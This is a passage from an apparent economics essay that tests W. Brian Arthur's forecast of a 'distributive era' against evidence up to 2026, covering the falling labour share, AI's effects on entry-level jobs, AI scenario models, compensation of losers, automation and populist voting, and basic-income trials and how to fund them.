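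The hidden forms of unemployment that Arthur describes have not spread much either. The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* for August 2026 reported that 4.4 million people worked part-time because they could not get full-time hours. The July figure was about 4.8 million, much the same as in October 2017, when fewer people had jobs. Independent contractors, who include many gig workers, rose only from 6.9 per cent of workers in 2017 to 7.4 per cent in 2023, though those figures cover only people's main jobs and leave out gigs on the side.

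Low pay is the most revealing test, because displaced workers crowding into the worst jobs should have held down wages there. Instead, the wages of low-paid Americans began to catch up from about 2015, helped by higher state minimum wages. The labour shortage after the pandemic sped this up, reversing about a third of the growth since 1980 in the gap between high and low wages, according to Autor, Dube and McGrew in *The Unexpected Compression* (2023). More recently, pay in general has fallen behind prices, with hourly wages rising by 3 per cent and prices by 3.7 per cent in the year to November 2026, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

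Arthur was right about the decline of travel agents, whose numbers have roughly halved since 2000. But the number of paralegals has grown, contrary to his claim that they were no longer employed in anything like their former numbers. Official figures put them at about 190,000 in 2000, 290,000 in 2016 and more than 360,000 in 2023.

He also wrote that algorithms were replacing radiologists. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals were offering a record number of training posts in radiology and that average pay had reached $520,000. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Doctors also order more scans when scans become cheaper and faster. Travel agents, by contrast, mainly made bookings, so they had much less left to sell once customers could book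 for themselves.

### A smaller share for workers

The data on the labour share fit Arthur's account much more closely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War until it began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

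Much of the fall in labour's share came before Arthur's essay, but the fall has continued. By the end of 2025 the share was nearly 5 per cent below its 2017 average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* index. That implies a share of about 56 per cent in 2017, about three percentage points more than in mid-2026. Three points of American business output is about $700 billion a year, more than $4,000 for each person in work.

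Another measure, from the Commerce Department, counts only employees' pay and benefits, which were 49.6 per cent of the whole economy's income in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The levels of the two measures are not comparable, but both are at or near record lows.

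A falling labour share does not have to make workers poorer. Their hourly pay, measured in terms of what businesses produce, grows at the rate of productivity growth plus the percentage change in their share. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose by 2.1 per cent and the labour share fell by 1.6 per cent, so hourly pay grew by about 0.5 per cent. Workers therefore received about a quarter of the productivity gain. The rest went to the owners of capital, and the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all company shares.

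AI probably has little to do with this so far. The share began falling two decades before ChatGPT, and the economist Gregory Daco argues in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Possible causes include offshoring, weaker unions, and the growth of very large, profitable firms that employ few people for their size. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) examines the third, which is close to Arthur's work on increasing returns and doesn't depend on machines replacing workers.

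### Is AI changing this?

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI, controlling for how each firm was doing. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself instead of assisting a person, as one would expect if AI were the cause.

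Timing is the main difficulty. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back as interest rates rose in 2022, so some of the fall may have happened without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no similar fall in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared.

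Both results may be right. A company that needs fewer people usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so people who don't yet have a job suffer first. If this is happening with AI, it would be repeating the pattern of the China shock, but with younger workers hurt more than older ones, and a study of existing employees would miss most of the harm. Anthropic (2026) accepts in its economic policy framework that employment growth has been weaker for entry-level workers in exposed jobs, even though it sells the technology.

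Call centres are a good place to look for larger effects, because demand for their work does not grow much when it gets cheaper. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. A company with the same number of problems to resolve would therefore need about 13 per cent fewer agents. An AI that handles calls without a human agent would reduce the number much further.

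### Anthropic's three scenarios

We can't tell from recent data what much more capable AI would do. Korinek and colleagues, working with Anthropic, used Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework to model the American economy to 2030. In their model, AI takes over some of the tasks of "cognitive" workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff), who must then look for jobs elsewhere. The researchers ran the model under three sets of assumptions and did not assign probabilities to them.

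| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks per automated task (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth, % a year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment, % | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Labour share, % (60 today) | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Cognitive wages, % change due to AI | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Other wages, % change due to AI | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |

The extreme scenario is the closest a formal model comes to Arthur's distributive era. Output is about a third higher than it would be without AI, but workers' total income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Almost 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed. But electricians and nurses do very well, because the model has no advanced robots to compete with them.

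The substantial scenario may be more instructive, because the unemployment rate alone would not reveal the fall in the labour share. Unemployment rises by less than a point, to a level that nobody would call a crisis, yet the labour share falls by four points in four years, nearly as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

The high unemployment in the extreme case depends heavily on assuming that AI creates no new tasks for people and that displaced workers find it far harder to change occupations than they have in the past. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model thought this case was better read as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the modest case understated what was already visible. The model also leaves out the fall in spending when people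 lose their incomes, which would make unemployment worse.

Korinek and colleagues expect the pressure on wages to be temporary. In standard models, investors keep building machines until the return on them is back to normal, and the gains from the technology end up in wages. Arthur expressed the same optimism in 2018, but it holds only while there is important work that machines can't do. Until wages recover, they calculate, it would take transfers of about 9 per cent of GDP in the extreme case to keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI. That is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, and the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 per cent better off. No government has ever compensated workers for a new technology on anything like that scale.

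## Why would distribution dominate politics, and what could replace wages?

Arthur argues that economists and engineers can work out how to produce more, but that sharing out what an economy produces is a political problem. He therefore expects politics to stay unsettled until people have a new way to get a share. He notes that jobs have been the main way for only 200 or 300 years. Before that, people relied on farm labour, small workshops, piecework or inheritance.

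The problems of production and distribution overlap. Governments influence production when they decide who may build where or how long a patent lasts, and sharing incomes more equally can change how much people produce. But an engineer can halve the cost of a washing machine without settling who should own the factory.

Arthur predicts three changes in the distributive era. Governments will judge policies by the jobs and access they provide, and will value growth only if it creates jobs. He points out that supporters of fracking already defended it on those grounds. Free-market ideas will lose support because they justify policies that leave whole classes of people worse off. Politics will go through a long upheaval, with populist parties promising better access to the economy. He thinks this has already begun among workers who have lost ground to digital processes and feel "a quiet anger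 about immigration, inequality, and arrogant elites".

### Can the winners pay the losers?

Arthur's case against free markets starts from standard economic theory, which holds that a free market wastes nothing under strict conditions. But freeing a market creates losers as well as winners, so everyone gains only if the winners compensate the losers. For example, when a government deregulates air travel, airlines with big hubs gain, while small airlines and people in remote places lose.

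Suppose a reform gives the winners 100 and costs the losers 60. If the winners pay the losers 80, each side ends up 20 better off, and any payment between 60 and 100 leaves both sides better off. Without a payment, the economy still gains 40, but the losers are 60 worse off. Arthur complains that the losers in America and Britain have rarely been compensated. They used to be able to find other jobs, he says, but that has become harder.

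Two months after Arthur's essay, though not in reply to it, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) studied the same problem for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. They argue that whether AI can benefit everyone depends partly on how much money is lost in redistribution. In the example above, suppose winners give up $1.50 for every dollar that reaches the losers, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Full compensation then costs the winners 90 and leaves them 10. If they give up $2 instead, it costs 120, more than they gained, and no payment can leave both sides better off. Workers who expect to lose then have good reason to oppose the technology, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machines in early 19th-century England.

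New technology can even make both sides poorer if markets work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. Better methods made crop prices collapse, and many farmers could not afford to move to the cities for work. They also bought fewer manufactured goods, which hurt workers in the cities. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest this as one interpretation of the Great Depression.

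They also argue that compensation makes up for missing insurance. If people could buy insurance before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators, they would insure against a machine making their skills worthless. Contracts would then require the winners to pay the losers. Nobody sells such insurance because an insurer can't write a policy on an invention nobody has thought of yet, and once people can describe the invention, the risk is real and the premium is high.

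Where workers are a majority, innovators as a group would be wise to share the gains, since voters could otherwise turn against the technology. But each company adds only a little to inequality and would rather let others pay, so many lobby for lower taxes instead. Arthur expects the politics of redistribution to dominate the new era, but Korinek and Stiglitz leave it aside as a separate and perhaps harder question.

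### Did machines cause the backlash?

Researchers have tested the link between automation and populist voting, mainly with data on industrial robots. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, compared 3,108 American counties. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the number of robots each industry added nationally between 2011 and 2015. They compared this exposure with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016.

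A county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots swung 1.3 percentage points further towards Donald Trump than one at the 25th percentile. The gap fell to about 0.4 points after the researchers controlled for demography, industry, Chinese imports and state. A place might have gained both robots and Trump voters for some other recent reason, so they also estimated exposure from where industries had been in 1980, which gave a gap of about 0.9 points. A further check using robot adoption in Europe was too imprecise to help once they included all the controls.

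Using the 0.9-point estimate, Frey and colleagues calculated that if robot exposure had barely grown, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency. With the 0.4-point estimate, the same calculation gives her only Michigan, and Trump still wins. The election was so close that many things could have decided it. For example, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) reported in *Importing Political Polarization?* that halving the growth in Chinese imports would have flipped the same three states.

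Their study compared areas by how much competition from Chinese imports had grown. More exposed counties (again at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th) swung about one point further towards the Republicans between the presidential elections of 2000 and 2016, though the result was only marginally significant. In elections to Congress, conservative Republicans gained in exposed areas with a white majority, and liberal Democrats gained in exposed areas without one, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Loss of access alone can't explain why the same shock moved voters in opposite directions.

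The link with automation looks stronger in Europe. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job is a poor guide to exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot may now work in a shop. The researchers therefore estimated what job each person would probably have had before robots spread, how easily a machine could do it, and how fast the country was adopting robots. People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked. Average support in the sample was only about 5 per cent.

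Other scholars explain the backlash by culture. In *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (2018), the political scientist Diana Mutz followed the same American voters from 2012 to 2016. She found that worries about the standing of their group predicted a switch to Trump much better than changes in personal finances, which predicted little. Anelli and colleagues still found an effect of robots after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and traditional values, but also found that automation interacts with these attitudes. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since someone who has lost a good job may be more receptive to a politician who blames immigrants.

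That would explain why Trump could benefit from automation while barely mentioning technology. Piero Stanig, quoted in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right*, suspects that economic distress turned voters to the right partly because unions had declined. In later work, Anelli and co-authors found that robots weakened unions in western Europe by shifting employment towards less unionised industries.

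Arthur expects people who lose access to demand a bigger share, but survey evidence on this is mixed. Thewissen and Rueda, in *Automation and the Welfare State* (2019), found that Europeans in routine jobs, which are easier to automate, were more in favour of redistribution. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told American workers about the threat from automation. The workers came to believe that machines threatened jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change.

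Many people would rather keep their jobs than receive compensation for losing them. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 85 per cent of Americans favoured restricting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs, and 58 per cent wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could give to machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. These are limits on production, and if governments imposed them, there would be less output to share.

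### AI in the elections of 2025 and 2026

AI was a minor issue for most voters in 2025. The AP Voter Poll of more than 17,000 people in New Jersey, Virginia, California and New York City found that economic worries dominated that November's elections (PBS, *Economy remains top concern for voters in 2025 election*, 2025). But AI was already affecting one of those worries, household power bills, because data centres use a lot of electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that anger about these bills helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey.

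In January 2026, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in polling by Blue Rose Research (2026), though it had risen in importance more than any other over the past year. Americans were more pessimistic than optimistic about its long-term effect on society, by 39 per cent to 18 per cent. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. In another poll, 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs (Harbath, *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*).

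Democrats regained control of Congress in November 2026. The economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024 now hurt his party, according to CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that large majorities of voters also opposed building data centres in their communities.

The dispute over data centres is about distribution, but not mainly in the way Arthur expected. Residents fear higher bills, while most of the gains go to technology companies and their customers elsewhere. This is a small version of the compensation problem, and it is easier to solve than most because a company could pay for its own power supply or cut its neighbours' bills. Voters who lose office work to AI may react differently from the factory workers in the robot studies, since many are graduates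 living in cities that vote Democratic.

### Would people stop working?

Arthur expects new parties to offer what he calls a "Scandinavian solution", in which capitalism guides production and government attends to who gets what. He thinks Europe will find this easier because the United States has never valued distribution above efficiency. He expects fewer jobs, shorter workweeks and more job sharing. In his view, people will "almost certainly" have a basic income, and many will receive pay for voluntary work such as mentoring the young.

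The Nordic countries are a poor model for an economy without enough jobs. They pay for generous services with high taxes, largely on wages and spending, so they need most adults to work. Their unemployment benefits and retraining would help people through a temporary shortage of jobs, but a permanent shortage would take away much of the Nordic system's funding.

The largest recent American test of regular cash payments is a trial run by the research group OpenResearch. The trial, reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), followed 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Of these, 1,000 chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison. Average household income had been about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent. OpenAI, whose co-founder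 Sam Altman thinks AI may make a basic income necessary, provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*.

The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents for every dollar received. People used the extra time mainly for leisure, and they did not find better jobs. They felt better in the first year, but not after that.

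A German trial found no fall in employment. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Income and Labor Supply*, studied people who received €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. They found a small but not statistically significant shift to part-time work. Recipients also reported better mental health than the comparison group, according to Sinar Daily's *Universal basic income does not stop people working*. But the analysis covered only 107 recipients and 1,580 people in the comparison group, so a fall in employment as large as the American one could easily go unnoticed.

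If Arthur is right about jobs, the American result is less of a problem than it looks. An hour of work that someone gives up reduces output when employers can't find staff, but when work is scarce it can go to somebody else who wants it, much as he imagined with shorter weeks and shared jobs. But neither trial tests a basic income as a replacement for wages. The payments were temporary, most of the economy carried on as before, and the recipients did not have to pay for the scheme through their taxes.

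### Who would pay?

Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 267 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. A person with no other income would still be below the official poverty line.

Tax revenue could grow even if wages did not, though it would shrink as a share of output. The common objection that governments rely on taxing wages, and so would lose revenue just when more people needed help, is therefore only partly right. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent. It raises 24. If output rises to 133 while total wages stay at 60, roughly as in the extreme AI scenario for 2030 described earlier, capital income rises to 73. Revenue rises to 29 but falls from 24 to about 22 per cent of output. To restore that share and also pay for transfers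 of 9 per cent of output, the government would have to tax capital income at about 35 per cent, more than double the old rate.

The money would exist, but investors might build less or move their profits abroad to avoid the higher tax. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend taxing things whose supply can't shrink in response, such as land. In their model, if machines could replace all workers, the gains would eventually go to whatever was in fixed supply, which a government could tax without reducing production. They also doubt that Bill Gates would have worked much less if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

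In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a smaller tax, of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models. To fund the $1,000 payment by itself, this tax would need AI sales of more than $100 trillion a year, over three times American GDP. It would also make helpful uses of AI more expensive, not only those that replace workers. The same year, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies, together with a 32-hour week at full pay.

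Another approach is to give people a share of the capital. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman proposed that large companies give 2.5 per cent of their value each year in shares to a public fund, which would also collect a tax on private land and pay every adult. Shareholders automatically receive more when profits take a larger part of national income, whereas a basic income funded from general taxes depends on a new budget every year. Public ownership would therefore work rather like the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz say is missing, but it has the same problem of timing. If the fund buys AI shares now, it has to pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, and taking shares without paying is a tax on their owners.

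Alaska has run a scheme of this kind since 1982. Its public fund invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019. A national fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would need $80 trillion to give every adult $12,000 a year, which is comparable to the value of all companies listed in the United States. The federal government has started on a far smaller scale, with a 2025 law that provides $1,000, invested in shares, for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5 per cent a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's 18th birthday.

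### Arthur's forecasts in late 2026

Political upheaval has continued, as Arthur predicted. The far-right Alternative for Germany won 12.6 per cent of the vote in September 2017, just before his essay appeared, and 20.8 per cent in February 2025. Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. But the American upheaval has happened within the two old parties, and no major new party offers a Scandinavian solution.

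Free trade has lost much of its support in Washington. Trump raised tariffs in 2018, Joe Biden kept most of them, and Trump imposed much larger ones in 2025, arguing in part that they would bring back factory jobs. This fits Arthur's expectation that neglecting the losers would discredit free markets. But tariffs are mostly meant to restore old jobs, and they do little for someone whose work is now done by software.

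Governments still value growth for its own sake. Data centres create few permanent jobs, yet the Trump administration has encouraged them in pursuit of what it called "total dominance in technology", as Fortune reported. The 2025 law that gave children investment accounts also cut taxes and health spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would make the poorest tenth of households worse off and the richest tenth better off.

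No large country has adopted a basic income, and the average American working week is about as long as it was in 2017. Care for the elderly has grown, but mainly as ordinary low-paid employment. The United States had nearly four million home health and personal care aides in 2023, and their median pay was about $16 an hour.
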